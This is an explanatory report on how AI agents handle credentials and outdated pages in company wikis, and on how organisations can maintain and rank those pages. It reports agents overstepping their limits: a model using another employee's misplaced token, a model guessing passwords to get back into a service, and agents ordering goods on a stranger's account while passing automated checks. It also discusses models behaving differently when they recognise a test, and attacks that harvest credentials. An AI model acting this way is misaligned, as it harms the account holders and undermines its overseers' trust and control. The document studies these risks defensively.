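Two months before the deletion, Anthropic published examples of similar behaviour in the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and Anthropic's tests of it, includes reports from employees who used the model before its release.

One employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it, though it could have asked the employee to log in. Anthropic writes that the model was aware the token belonged to a different user.

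In the second case, the model needed information from Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for searching it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to ask a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the name of the model's user. This case is less clear-cut because the token gave access to the user's own account, Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, and an employee with the same problem might have asked the same bot. But the user hadn't agreed to post anything, and colleagues who saw the message would have thought the user wrote it.

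These two anecdotes come from hundreds of observations and don't show how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code during internal use, and again found occasional cases of what it calls aggressively acquiring authentication tokens. Anthropic says prompting can reduce some of this excess initiative in coding, and that it changed Claude Code accordingly. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, another company's product, so those changes wouldn't have applied to it.

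Later models seem to do this less. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately, made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored in internal use. In one of the rarer cases, an unfinished version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service, tried common passwords, and eventually found another way in that had been left open. Anthropic also found some training episodes in which the model worked around a restriction to reach credentials or tools it wasn't supposed to have. Opus 5 used tools recklessly considerably less often than earlier models, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did.

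A rate of 0.01% is one response in 10,000. Agents produce many responses per task. If a company's systems resemble Anthropic's and its agents generate a million responses a month, it could still see up to 100 such attempts each month.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Using a stranger's token would be one way to exceed those limits, so the improvement probably extends to found credentials, though the claim is much broader than credentials.

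Results from simulated tests also need some caution, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. In 43% of the test transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour. A model that behaves carefully because it treats the situation as a test might be less careful with a token it finds in ordinary use. Monitoring everyday use, as with Opus 5, is less open to this objection.

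A company with tokens in its wiki most needs to know what an agent does once it has found a credential. None of these rates measures that, because they count attempts as a share of everything the model did, and most of the time the model presumably had no stray credential in front of it.

### From seeing a password to changing an account

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured this for a different kind of store. Some AI assistants serve many people and keep notes from earlier sessions in a shared memory. A note with Alice's password, written while the assistant was helping Alice, may therefore come up while it is helping Bob, without any attack, as with the old runbook.

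The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 invented users and imitations of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They separated three events that are easy to confuse:

- Exposure, $E$: another user's credential is in the model's input.
- Use, $B$: the agent does at least one thing while logged in as another user.
- Change, $S$: the other user's account is different at the end of the task.

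The probability of harm is then

$$\Pr[S]=\Pr[E]\times\Pr[B\mid E]\times\Pr[S\mid B]$$

where $\Pr[B\mid E]$ is the chance that the agent uses a credential it has been exposed to, and $\Pr[S\mid B]$ is the chance that using it changes something. Suppose the administrator token comes up in half of the retailer's database incidents, the agent uses it in a fifth of those, and half of the uses change something. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one incident in 20.

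The formula is exact only if agents can't get into another user's account without a credential from their input, and if accounts change only when someone is logged into them. Both assumptions held in AppWorld. In 500 runs without any stored notes, no agent entered a stranger's account. Outside AppWorld, the first assumption could fail, for example if an agent guessed a password correctly. The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't change an account, such as reading someone's email.

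With 763 past logins in the shared store and five notes retrieved per task, the notes included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of note style, query and search method, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. It fell to zero only when each user had a separate store.

However, the models rarely used another user's login, so measuring exposure alone would have greatly overestimated the danger. With ordinary notes about earlier sessions, a DeepSeek model never used one in 60 tasks. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it used one in 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

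### When the only password is someone else's

To test when agents use such credentials, So and colleagues gave each agent a list of the current user's logins, but replaced one with another person's working login for the same app. The agent had no other login for that app. The list's heading described the logins as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The only sign of the problem was the username, which usually resembled somebody else's name.

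Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. They used the other person's login in 28 to 33 tasks (80% to 94%) and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. Exposure was certain, so its probability in the formula is 1. Sonnet 5 used the login in 31 tasks and changed the account in 15 of those, so the probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. The DeepSeek model also used the login in 31 tasks but changed the account in only 10, so the probability of harm was 29%.

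The researchers then kept the same logins and changed only the wording around them. In one version, a tag at the end of each line named the account's owner. Another version replaced the list with short notes, each recording that the assistant had logged into an app in an "earlier session". The last version used the same notes but added the name of the person each session was for. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 35, in which each model used the wrong person's login.

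| Model | List, no owner | List, owner in a tag at the end | Notes, no owner | Notes, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because only the names differ. Across these runs and 60 similar pairs from an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner reduced use of the wrong login from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. Three of the models almost never used the wrong login even when the owner wasn't named, so naming the owner could make little difference for them. The effect was larger for the other four, whose use fell from 91 of 200 runs to 1 of 200.

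When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the note in 17 of 35 tasks if it didn't name the owner and in none if it did, so they weren't simply matching the name in the note to the name in an email address. Naming the owner on just the one wrong line was also enough to stop the models from using the note.

A tag at the end of the line was much less effective for most models, perhaps because the heading had already described the whole list as the user's. Naming the owner at the start of each line, under the same heading, reduced use of the wrong login to 4 tasks for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. This version also changed the grammar of the line, so position may not be the whole explanation.

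Telling agents to check who owned a credential helped less than naming the owner in the list. So and colleagues told agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person they were helping. When the list didn't name the owners, DeepSeek still used the wrong login in 13 of 35 tasks, GPT-5.4 in 18 and Sonnet in 25. An agent that doesn't know whose password it has can't reliably follow a rule about ownership. In Xu and Wu's study, one added sentence was enough to stop coding agents from following outdated conventions, but those agents could see both the documentation and the code, so they had what they needed to apply the instruction.

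Naming a credential's owner only helps if the name is correct. When every note named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 tasks and Sonnet in 19. When the false owner came at the start of each line in the list, the figures rose to 32 and 30, about as high as when no owner was named. The researchers therefore recommend taking the owner from the user's login session rather than letting a model work it out later.

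Naming the owners of logins may also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. When the notes contained only the user's own logins, agents completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 with notes that named the owner than with no notes. But agents relied on notes less than on lists even without names, so the format may explain part of the drop.

### A finished task in the wrong account

Checking whether the agent finished its task doesn't reliably reveal that it used the wrong account. In one run, a user named Andrew Brown asked for a pair of wireless earbuds. The only Amazon login in the list belonged to Katie Simpson and was tagged with her name. The DeepSeek agent logged in as Simpson, ordered the earbuds for $230 with her saved card, and had them sent to her address. The run passed all nine tests in AppWorld's automatic check.

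Most runs with the wrong login failed their task, but in total 29 runs with DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed the official check while using another person's account. A company that reviews only failed tasks would miss these runs, even though a purchase on the wrong card is worse than a failed purchase.

The agents seldom noticed that they were in someone else's account. In one set of runs, Sonnet looked at the account's profile after only 5 of 116 logins with someone else's credentials, and DeepSeek after 12 of 98. A person who saw a mailbox full of a stranger's messages would probably realise the mistake quickly. When Sonnet was asked to star a user's conversations with her coworkers, it went through a man's mailbox instead and changed 54 of his conversations.

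### From shared memory to a wiki

The experiment involved a simulated assistant's memory, and the researchers designed the risky situation to isolate the effect of wording, not to estimate how often such mistakes happen. In a smaller test with a simulated shop's customer service agent, another customer's record came up in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent was no more likely to open the wrong customer's data than it was without stored notes. That agent had to verify each customer's identity before acting, a step that neither a wiki nor a system that accepts any valid token has.

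The distinction between exposure and use should apply to a wiki with little change. If a scan finds 200 tokens on pages that an agent can search, the company knows roughly how many are exposed, but not how many the agent would use or what it could change with them. The AppWorld results suggest that the agent could use almost none or almost all of them, depending on what else it has available and how the pages present the tokens.

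The old runbook is more like the risky situation than the ordinary one, because the agent has no login of its own that works with the restore tool, and the page lists a single token. An agent that uses that token is following the runbook correctly, just as the AppWorld agents were arguably following the heading on their list.

Ownership is harder to define in a wiki, though. Katie Simpson's password belongs to Katie Simpson, but an administrator token may belong to a team, a piece of software or nobody in particular. Writing "owner: database team" next to the token might make an agent that works for that team more willing to use it. At PocketOS, a correct owner label would have named PocketOS, the company the agent was working for. The agent's mistake was using the token for the wrong purpose. A label such as "only for changing web domains" would have addressed that mistake, but the researchers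 didn't test labels that state a purpose or an end date.

The GitHub case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on owners' names to deter agents, since Opus 4.6 used a token it had identified as someone else's. One possible explanation for the difference is that AppWorld agents could always reject the wrong login, look up the current user's own password with a single command, and carry on, whereas Opus 4.6 had no legitimate way to continue without stopping to ask. Whether an owner's name still deters an agent that has no other way to finish its task is an open question, and that situation may be the more common one in a wiki.

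### What makes use more likely

In nearly every real case, the agent's task was blocked. PocketOS's agent had mismatched credentials, Opus 4.6 had no GitHub login and no search tool, and the early Opus 5 had lost its login. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model rarely tried to get around restrictions, and did so most often when it lacked credentials or faced an outage. But in AppWorld, agents used the wrong login even though they weren't blocked and could have looked up the right one. Agents seem to go looking for credentials because they are blocked, but to use a password already in their input just because it is convenient.

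An experiment by So and colleagues suggests that agents are less likely to use the wrong login when they find more than one. When So and colleagues added the user's own login next to the wrong one, use of the wrong one fell from 31 of 35 tasks to 1 for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. With three strangers' logins instead of one, it fell to 10 and 3, perhaps because the different names made it obvious that the logins couldn't all belong to one person. A company that removes most of the tokens from its wiki therefore reduces its exposure, but could make an agent more likely to use the last one.

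The lack of an owner's name is the factor with the strongest experimental support, subject to the reservation about blocked agents. It is also likely to be common in wikis, because someone who pastes a token into a page for colleagues has little reason to say whose it is when everyone on the team already knows.

Broad permissions may not make an agent more likely to try a token, because it often can't tell what the token permits until it tries. They do increase the last factor in the formula, the chance that using the token changes something. If the PocketOS token had permitted only changes to domains, the agent would have received an error instead of deleting a database, though it might then have looked for another token.

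All of these conditions apply to the retailer's agent if it finds the old runbook during an outage. It might still not use the token, since the real cases became public because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the agents that found a token and didn't use it. But the conditions suggest that the retailer shouldn't rely on the low rates in everyday use, because those rates come mostly from agents that had a better option than using a credential they found.

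### When somebody asks for the password

Intruders can also search for these credentials on purpose, a technique MITRE calls RAG Credential Harvesting. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a related entry, *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, which covers agents that reach documents through connected tools instead of a search index. Its listed sources include SharePoint, Google Drive, GitHub, email, Slack and note-taking apps. Keeping a wiki out of the index therefore doesn't remove the risk if an agent can still open the pages directly.

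An intruder only needs the agent to display the password, not to log in with it, so the agent's reluctance to use other people's credentials offers no protection. A note that names each password's owner and purpose can make an agent more careful, but it could also help the intruder by showing which passwords are worth stealing.

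## How can an organisation keep its pages current?

The retailer's old runbook went out of date when engineers moved the orders database to the cloud. They did their job and wrote a new recovery page, but nobody was responsible for finding the pages that the move had made wrong.

### Why pages decay

Authors get some reward for writing a page but very little for maintaining it. *Software Engineering at Google* explains in its documentation chapter that documents take effort up front and mostly benefit later readers. The author of a new page can expect fewer questions from colleagues. Correcting an old page often doesn't reduce questions further, because colleagues who find an answer there stop asking, whether or not the answer is right.

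The person who changes a system may also have no part in writing or maintaining its page. The team that moved the orders database may never have seen the old runbook, and the runbook's author may have left. The University of Waterloo, which uses Confluence, told its staff that a page's creator used to remain its owner even after leaving, until Atlassian let people transfer ownership.

Readers who notice an error tend to work around it rather than correct it. An engineer who finds a dead server name at 3 a.m. looks up the right one and carries on, much as Mehtiyev and colleagues' coding agents did. Some team pages at Google became so cumbersome that only "the brave or the desperate" would fix them.

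When Google retired an internal wiki called GooWiki, it found that nobody had viewed or updated around 90% of the pages in the previous few months. An error on a page that nobody opens does little harm, which may be why companies have put up with so many. But a search index usually includes those pages too, so an agent could read one that nobody has opened in years.

Wang (2026) reports in a *Fortune* commentary that agents made 257 million requests in August to documentation sites hosted by Mintlify, while people loaded 131 million pages. Wang runs Mintlify and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The figures probably cover mostly product documentation for customers, and an agent may make several requests to answer one question. Wang's opinion that nobody at most companies is responsible for fixing the problem fits the incentives that Google describes.

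### Owners and review dates

The simplest remedy is to name an owner for every page, so that people know whom to contact when they find an error or move a database the page mentions. Microsoft recommends at least two owners for each SharePoint site, so that the site still has an owner if one resigns. Atlassian's *Easily manage content at scale* describes how Confluence administrators can list pages without active owners and reassign them in bulk. This is quick, but an employee who is assigned 300 pages at once probably hasn't read them.

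A review date can prompt a page's owner to check it. At Google, many documents carry a "freshness date", a short note with the owner's username and the date of the last review. If nobody touches the document for, say, three months, the owner gets an email. For documents stored with code, changing the date requires a code review, so a second person sees the claim that the page is still right. Google found that more teams adopted the practice when the page displayed a "Last reviewed by" line, but it gives no figures on whether the pages became more accurate.

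Atlassian offers something similar. In *Verified Pages*, Avinoam (2024) announced a check mark that only a page's owner or an administrator can set, with an optional automation that removes the mark from inactive pages and emails the owner. One customer replied that everybody who creates a page owns it, so any author can verify their own work, and Avinoam confirmed this. Another wrote that employees had received about 100 emails about inactive pages and started to ignore them.

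Two customers also noticed that Confluence changes a page's "last updated" date when the automation changes the page's status. A comment on Atlassian's *Verified Pages* from August 2025 has the same complaint. A search system that favours recent pages might therefore move an old runbook up the results on the day the automation marks it as unverified.

Some reviews don't check the content of pages. Microsoft's *Request recurring site attestations for SharePoint sites* describes a policy that asks owners every 3, 6 or 12 months to confirm that a site is still needed and that its members and permissions are right. An owner could truthfully confirm all of this for a site that contains the old runbook. Administrators also choose what happens when nobody answers, and one option is to take no action. The University of Waterloo's *Inactive SharePoint sites* describes such a setup, in which the reminders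 continue and the site stays as it is.

### Unused is different from wrong

Software can't easily tell whether a page is correct, so most automatic clean-up tools look for unused pages. Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with Copilot in SharePoint* describes a tool that lists pages without recent views or edits and suggests demoting them. A demoted page gets a banner saying that nobody maintains it, and it ranks lower in search and agent results.

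This might well catch the old runbook, but it might also catch the new one, because a recovery page can go a year without a reader if the database doesn't fail. The tool would then suggest demoting both, even though somebody will need the new one in the next outage. It would also miss an outdated page on purchasing limits that employees open every day. A filter by date, such as Microsoft's example of indexing only Confluence pages modified in the last two years, would likewise exclude the old runbook along with every correct page that hasn't needed a change in that time.

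Whole sites are even harder to judge by activity. Under the policy in Microsoft's *Manage inactive sites using Site lifecycle management*, a site counts as active if someone views a file or posts in a connected Teams channel, or even if the site's mailbox receives an email. A newsletter could presumably keep an abandoned site active for years. If a site becomes inactive and its owner ignores three monthly reminders, the policy can make it read-only. An agent can still read the old runbook, but the owner can't correct it until an administrator unlocks the site.

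These tools can still reduce the number of pages a person has to check. Every six months, a Microsoft manager who runs the company's internal technical support site scans for pages to retire or refresh. He considers the software's suggestions and makes the decision himself.

### A header with an expiry date

A review date shows when somebody last looked, but leaves the reader to judge how long the review is good for. An expiry date answers that in advance. Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, proposes putting it in a short header at the top of each document, in a fixed format that software can read. The header also records where the content came from and who verified it. With Wu's fields, the old runbook might have looked like this after a last review in October 2024, two months before the migration:

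```yaml
type: Runbook
title: Recovering the orders database
description: Restores last night's backup onto orders-db-1
sources:
  - title: orders-db-1 setup notes
verified:
  by: human:database-team
  at: 2024-10-01T00:00:00Z
stale_after: 2025-04-01T00:00:00Z
```

From April 2025, this header gives an agent that receives it a written reason to doubt the restore command. Between December and April, the header still marks the page as current even though the server is gone, so the agent has no such warning.

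Fixed review dates always leave some gap of this kind. If reviews come every $T$ months and a change is equally likely at any point between them, the page is wrong for an average of $T/2$ months before the next review. With six-month reviews that is about 13 weeks, in which an agent that reads the page 200 times a week would read it 2,600 times. Reviewing more often shortens the gap but takes more staff time. A wiki with 5,000 pages already needs 10,000 reviews a year at six-month intervals, and at ten minutes each they would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. It makes more sense to review pages with commands or spending limits often and the rest less often.

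The `stale_after` date marks when somebody should check the page again, and the page may still be correct after that date. An agent that rejected every page past its date could be left without a runbook during an outage because a reviewer was on holiday. It would do better to check the live system or ask a person before running anything from such a page.

Whoever carries out the migration can close the gap by changing the date to the day of the migration. They should also name the new page. Wu's example has no field for this, so the retailer would have to add one, such as `superseded_by`. The two large models in Ahmed and colleagues' study followed an explicit end date in nearly every case, which is a good reason to expect such a line to work. Wu tested the design as a whole on 200 customer support questions but did not measure the effect of the header fields separately.

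The header also has to reach the model. Software that splits the page into passages needs to attach the header to every passage, or the model will receive the restore command without it. The fields must also be accurate. Wu's example records the software that generated a document separately from the team that verified it. Wu's conversion program writes most of the header automatically, which risks inaccurate metadata. If a program also filled in `verified`, that field would be worthless.

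### Replacing, archiving and storing pages with code

Google advises teams to remove a document that no longer serves a purpose, or to mark it as obsolete and link to the new one. Even someone who doesn't own the page can help by writing "This no longer works!" on it. For an agent, the best replacement text is short. If the retailer cuts the old runbook down to one line that names the new recovery page, the search can no longer return the old restore command. An agent that follows an old link can still find the new page, which it couldn't do if the old one were deleted.

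Archiving keeps the old text for people who need the history. Atlassian's *Archive content items* explains that an archived Confluence page disappears from the navigation tree and quick search. Old links to it still work, though Atlassian labels them as archived.

All of this depends on somebody remembering the old page at the right moment. They are more likely to remember if the documentation is stored beside the code, because an engineer can update both in one change and a reviewer can ask why the runbook isn't included. Google recommends storing them together wherever possible. Documentation stored this way can still become outdated. Treude and Baltes found outdated lines in instruction files, as did Mehtiyev and colleagues, and all of those files were stored with code.

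An organisation can go further by recording each fact in only one place. Google keeps its reference documentation in the source code and found little benefit in generating a separate copy. Similarly, a purchasing page could display the approval limit directly from the invoicing system, so that the page would update whenever the setting changed. This approach doesn't work well for procedures and explanations, which make up most of a wiki.

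### Repairing pages automatically

Readers rarely report errors, so a company could use the work they already do to look for errors in its pages. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system that does this with support tickets. Masoero, who works at Amazon, ran it for 43 days on the support queue of a service for analysing A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

When a ticket arrives, an agent called TriAgent drafts an answer using only the documentation. The engineer on duty sees the draft and writes the real answer. A second agent compares the two and records anything the engineer knew that the documentation lacked. A third agent drafts a correction, checks it and submits it. A person has to approve the correction before it goes into the documentation.

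In one case, a user's analysis job had disappeared. TriAgent suggested that an automated process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer knew that a scheduled patch had restarted the machine, and that the restarted job had hit an undocumented time limit. The engineer only had to answer the ticket for the system to detect that the time limit was missing from the documentation.

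TriAgent handled 499 tickets, and the whole system found 92 gaps in the documentation. To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent use the repaired documentation to redo 35 tickets it had been unsure about. Three language models judged the new answer better in 71.4% of cases, and a person who compared the same pairs without knowing which answer was new mostly agreed. Masoero did not test new tickets on the same subjects.

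More than 90% of the gaps were missing information, so the results provide little evidence about outdated pages. The part of the system most relevant to the retailer's problem is a program that detects code changes and looks up which documents they affect. It found nothing in 43 days, but it could check only the 21 documents that somebody had already linked to particular code. Those documents may have stayed correct, or the program may have missed something. Such a program could have flagged the retailer's old runbook only if someone had linked it to orders-db-1 before the migration.

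### What unreviewed errors would do

Masoero extracted 1,121 factual statements from 192 of TriAgent's answers and had the three judges compare each one with the engineer's reply.

| Judges' verdict | Statements |
|---|---|
| The engineer's reply supports it | 245 |
| The engineer's reply contradicts it | 57 |
| The engineer's reply doesn't cover it | 813 |
| No majority | 6 |

Of the 302 statements that the judges could check, 245 were correct, or 81.1%. The figure depends a good deal on the judge. A fourth model, from the same developer as TriAgent's own, counted 279 statements as correct and 164 as wrong, or 63% correct. The 81.1% figure is also only for answers to tickets, because Masoero didn't grade the documentation drafts in this way. The drafts may be better, since the agent writing them has a record of what the engineer knew.

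Suppose, though, that drafts were wrong as often as answers, and that each added five independent statements to a page. The chance that a draft contained at least one error would be

$$1-0.811^5\approx 0.65$$

Even if the 57 contradicted statements were the only errors among all 1,121, the result would be about 23%. A company trying to get rid of wrong pages would be adding new ones at a considerable rate if it published every draft unread.

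An error also does more damage on a page than in a ticket. When TriAgent guessed wrong about the missing job, an engineer was there to correct it, and only one user was waiting. If the guess had gone into the documentation, the agent would have found it there the next time, with a recent date and an official source, and could have repeated it with more confidence. The system would detect the error only if an engineer contradicted the page, and a busy engineer might approve an answer that matches the documentation. Masoero requires human approval for essentially this reason.

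It is less clear how thorough that approval was. The agent drafts a correction in under five minutes, but Masoero did not measure how long people took to check one, and the system's records mark most of the 92 gaps as fixed in a single batch at the end. A person with dozens of drafts to approve may not read each one closely. Waiting for approval is also risky. In Guda and colleagues' study, the lender's agent kept using an old policy until somebody approved the new one. A company can reduce this risk by marking the old page as under revision as soon as the system finds a problem, since that label needs much less checking than a new procedure.

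### Copies that outlive the page

Correcting the wiki doesn't immediately correct what agents read, because many of them search a copy. Microsoft's connector for Confluence, which copies pages into the index that Copilot searches, looks for new and edited pages every 15 minutes by default. It detects deleted pages and changed permissions only when it goes through the whole wiki, once a day. If the retailer deletes the old runbook in the morning, Copilot may keep finding it until the next day.

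With these settings, an edit takes effect faster than a deletion. To remove outdated instructions quickly, an administrator could replace the runbook's text with a link to the new page, wait for the index to update, and then delete the old page. Administrators can also choose longer intervals. In its advice on deletions for a related service, Microsoft only encourages them to stay under 14 days.

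Archived pages can stay in the copy for longer, because the copying software may not treat them as deleted. In January 2026, afleury (2026), a customer of the AI assistant Moveworks, reported in *Confluence Connector* that the assistant still copied archived Confluence pages and used them in its answers. According to afleury, Moveworks' support team confirmed that the assistant couldn't exclude these pages automatically. The workaround was to put the word "archive" in the web address of each archived section and filter on that word.

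Sources disagree on whether Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, reads archived pages. Schuuudi (2025), in *How to avoid Rovo using archived content in CHAT results?*, complained of outdated answers from archived pages. Another user couldn't reproduce this, and Schuuudi became less sure after repeating one test. Part of Schuuudi's evidence was a Rovo agent's statement that it used archived content. This is weak because a model's description of its own search may be wrong. In a discussion started by Dmitriev (2025), an Atlassian partner company stated that Rovo excludes archived pages completely. Baxter (2026), in *Do Rovo Agents by default read archived pages?*, still couldn't find a clear answer in May 2026. A separate Atlassian bug report, *Archived pages appearing in Confluence Quick Search*, describes archived pages that appear in a user's search results after that user has opened them through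 an old link.

Agent memory may be the hardest copy to clear, because deleting a wiki page does not normally update the agent's memory. D'Antonio and Xie's agent could look up its earlier replies to tickets. If the retailer's agent can do the same and once quoted the restore command in a reply, the command will still be there after the runbook is deleted. The same applies to agents that work from rewritten notes, as some did in Devanathan and colleagues' tests. If each note had a `sources` field like Wu's that recorded the page it came from, the company could find every note that depends on a deleted page.

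The retailer can check its own systems for leftover copies without knowing how each product works. After removing the old runbook, staff can search the index, the ticket history and the agent's notes for "orders-db-1", and then ask the agent how to restore the orders database. If the answer still mentions the old server a day later, a copy remains somewhere.

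## How should a search system rank sources by age and authority?

Even a well-maintained wiki has some outdated pages, so the search system has to choose between old and new ones. A common approach is to give recent pages a bonus. One simple version is

$$\text{score}=0.8\times\text{relevance}+0.2\times 2^{-\text{age}/\text{half-life}}$$

Relevance is a number from 0 to 1, such as the similarity between the question and the passage. The second term is the recency bonus, which starts at 0.2 for a new page and halves with every half-life. With a half-life of 180 days, a page last edited 900 days ago is five half-lives old, so its bonus is 0.2 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.006.

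The table applies this rule to two searches, with illustrative numbers.

| Search | Page | Relevance | Days since last edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to restore the orders database | Old runbook | 0.86 | 900 | 0.694 |
| How to restore the orders database | New recovery page | 0.78 | 60 | 0.783 |
| Who may have an administrator account | Security policy, still valid | 0.86 | 900 | 0.694 |
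| Who may have an administrator account | Meeting note | 0.70 | 10 | 0.752 |

In the first search, the new page correctly ranks above the old runbook because its bonus outweighs the runbook's lead in relevance. In the second, a note in which somebody may only have suggested a change ranks above the policy that applies.

A smaller recency bonus, with recency weighted at 0.12 and relevance at 0.88, would put the right page first in both searches, but only because the note is less relevant than the recovery page. If the note's relevance were also 0.78, no weight or half-life would give the right result in both. The old runbook and the policy have the same relevance and age, so they always get the same score. The note is newer than the recovery page, so it would always score at least as high. Any setting that put the recovery page above the runbook would therefore also put the note above the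 policy. The formula has no term for the difference between the two old pages, which is that only the runbook has been replaced.

### What recency bonuses do in tests

A half-life that is too short can rank an outdated page above a newer one. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), the agent software OpenClaw uses a half-life of 30 days. In the formula above, that half-life would give the recovery page a score of 0.674 and the old runbook 0.688, so the wrong page would rank first. The half-life is so short that the formula treats a 60-day-old page as nearly as stale as a 900-day-old one.

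Some systems multiply relevance by recency instead of adding the two, which lowers the scores of old pages much more. After 900 days, the security policy would keep only 1/32 of its relevance, for a score of 0.027, and almost any recent page would outrank it. With the additive formula, a page can never overcome a relevance gap of more than 0.25.

*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) tested the additive formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five searches such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. A recency bonus with a 14-day half-life did so in two or three of the five searches, depending on its weight. The heavier weight also lowered the share of relevant results in the top ten from 84% to 68%.

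Grofsky applied the formula to all 4,500 descriptions. Many systems save time by re-ranking only the most similar results, but in four of the five searches the newest relevant description was not among the 50 most similar, so a system that re-ranked only those 50 would have missed it regardless of any bonus.

These searches asked for the latest item, so the newest relevant result was right by definition. Favoring newer sources can make results worse when a question doesn't depend on recency. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and UCLA, rated re-rankers out of 100 by how high they placed the right passages. Adding a recency score raised the rating from 62.4 to 77.8 for facts that had changed, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 for facts that hadn't. The passages about unchanged facts had random dates, so the loss on a real wiki might be smaller.

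*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that favouring recent articles lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on news questions, from 45.0% to 38.1%. Favouring articles from around the date in question raised accuracy to 48.8%, but that test supplied the correct date. When software had to extract the date from the question, it succeeded for only 37.8% of questions, and accuracy rose to just 45.9%.

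A search system can also use a different half-life for each kind of information. Syed and colleagues found that in the medical records of 100 patients, searches for diagnoses worked best with no recency adjustment, while searches for laboratory results needed the fastest decay. Similarly, the retailer could demote its on-call schedule within days and never demote its fire-exit plan because of age. But this still wouldn't distinguish an outdated runbook from a valid one of the same age.

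An and colleagues had more success using a language model as the re-ranker and having software repeatedly revise the model's instructions to correct ranking errors. One version scored 77.7 on changed facts and 61.0 on unchanged ones, so it gained about as much as the recency score without the loss on unchanged facts. This is probably because a language model can take the question into account when weighing a source's age.

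The wording of the question still affected the results. Before the revision, the same re-ranker scored 66.3 on questions that explicitly asked for the most recent fact, but 58.5 on questions that only implied it, such as who "is handling" a team's coaching. An engineer who asks how to restore the orders database also only implies that they want the current procedure.

### When the dates are wrong

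Ahmed and colleagues tested how much a re-ranker depends on accurate dates. It scored each document as

$$s=0.5\times\text{similarity}+0.5\times r+0.1\times u$$

Here $r$ is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest, and $u$ is 1 if the document contains explicit supersession language and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows the share of answers that outdated documents overturned, first with ordinary similarity search and then with the re-ranker.

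| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker cut overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically clear. Without dates, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any subject, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

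More than half of the answers were overturned even with correct dates. One reason may be how the formula scales years. In an index spanning 40 years, a document that is five years newer gains only about 0.06, which a small difference in similarity can cancel out. A company that copied the formula would need to be careful with $u$, because "this page replaces the old runbook" and "the new page replaces this runbook" use nearly the same words but should have opposite effects.

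A single event can make every date in a wiki wrong. Suppose the retailer moves its wiki to a new product, and the import software records the day of the move as every page's "last modified" date. The old runbook and the recovery page now get the same recency bonus, so the runbook ranks higher on relevance alone. If the retailer imports its current pages first and its archive a month later, the archived pages will look newer than the current ones.

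The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping the original dates in a separate field during the move. It can also rank pages by their last human review instead of their last edit, because typo corrections and automatic status changes can reset the edit date. If thousands of pages suddenly have the same date, the retailer should turn off the recency bonus until somebody has fixed the dates.

### Filter first, then rank

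A better method is to decide which pages still apply before comparing their scores. The system would work in this order:

1. Remove pages whose validity has ended or that another page has superseded.
2. Rank the remaining pages by the standing of their source and their relevance.
3. Give the model each page's owner, status and validity period together with the text.

For the first step, a page passes if

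$$\text{valid from}\le t<\text{valid to}$$

where $t$ is the date that the question concerns, normally today. The old runbook's validity ended on the day of the migration, so the filter removes it however relevant it is. The security policy has no end date and stays in. A missed review date doesn't count as an end date.

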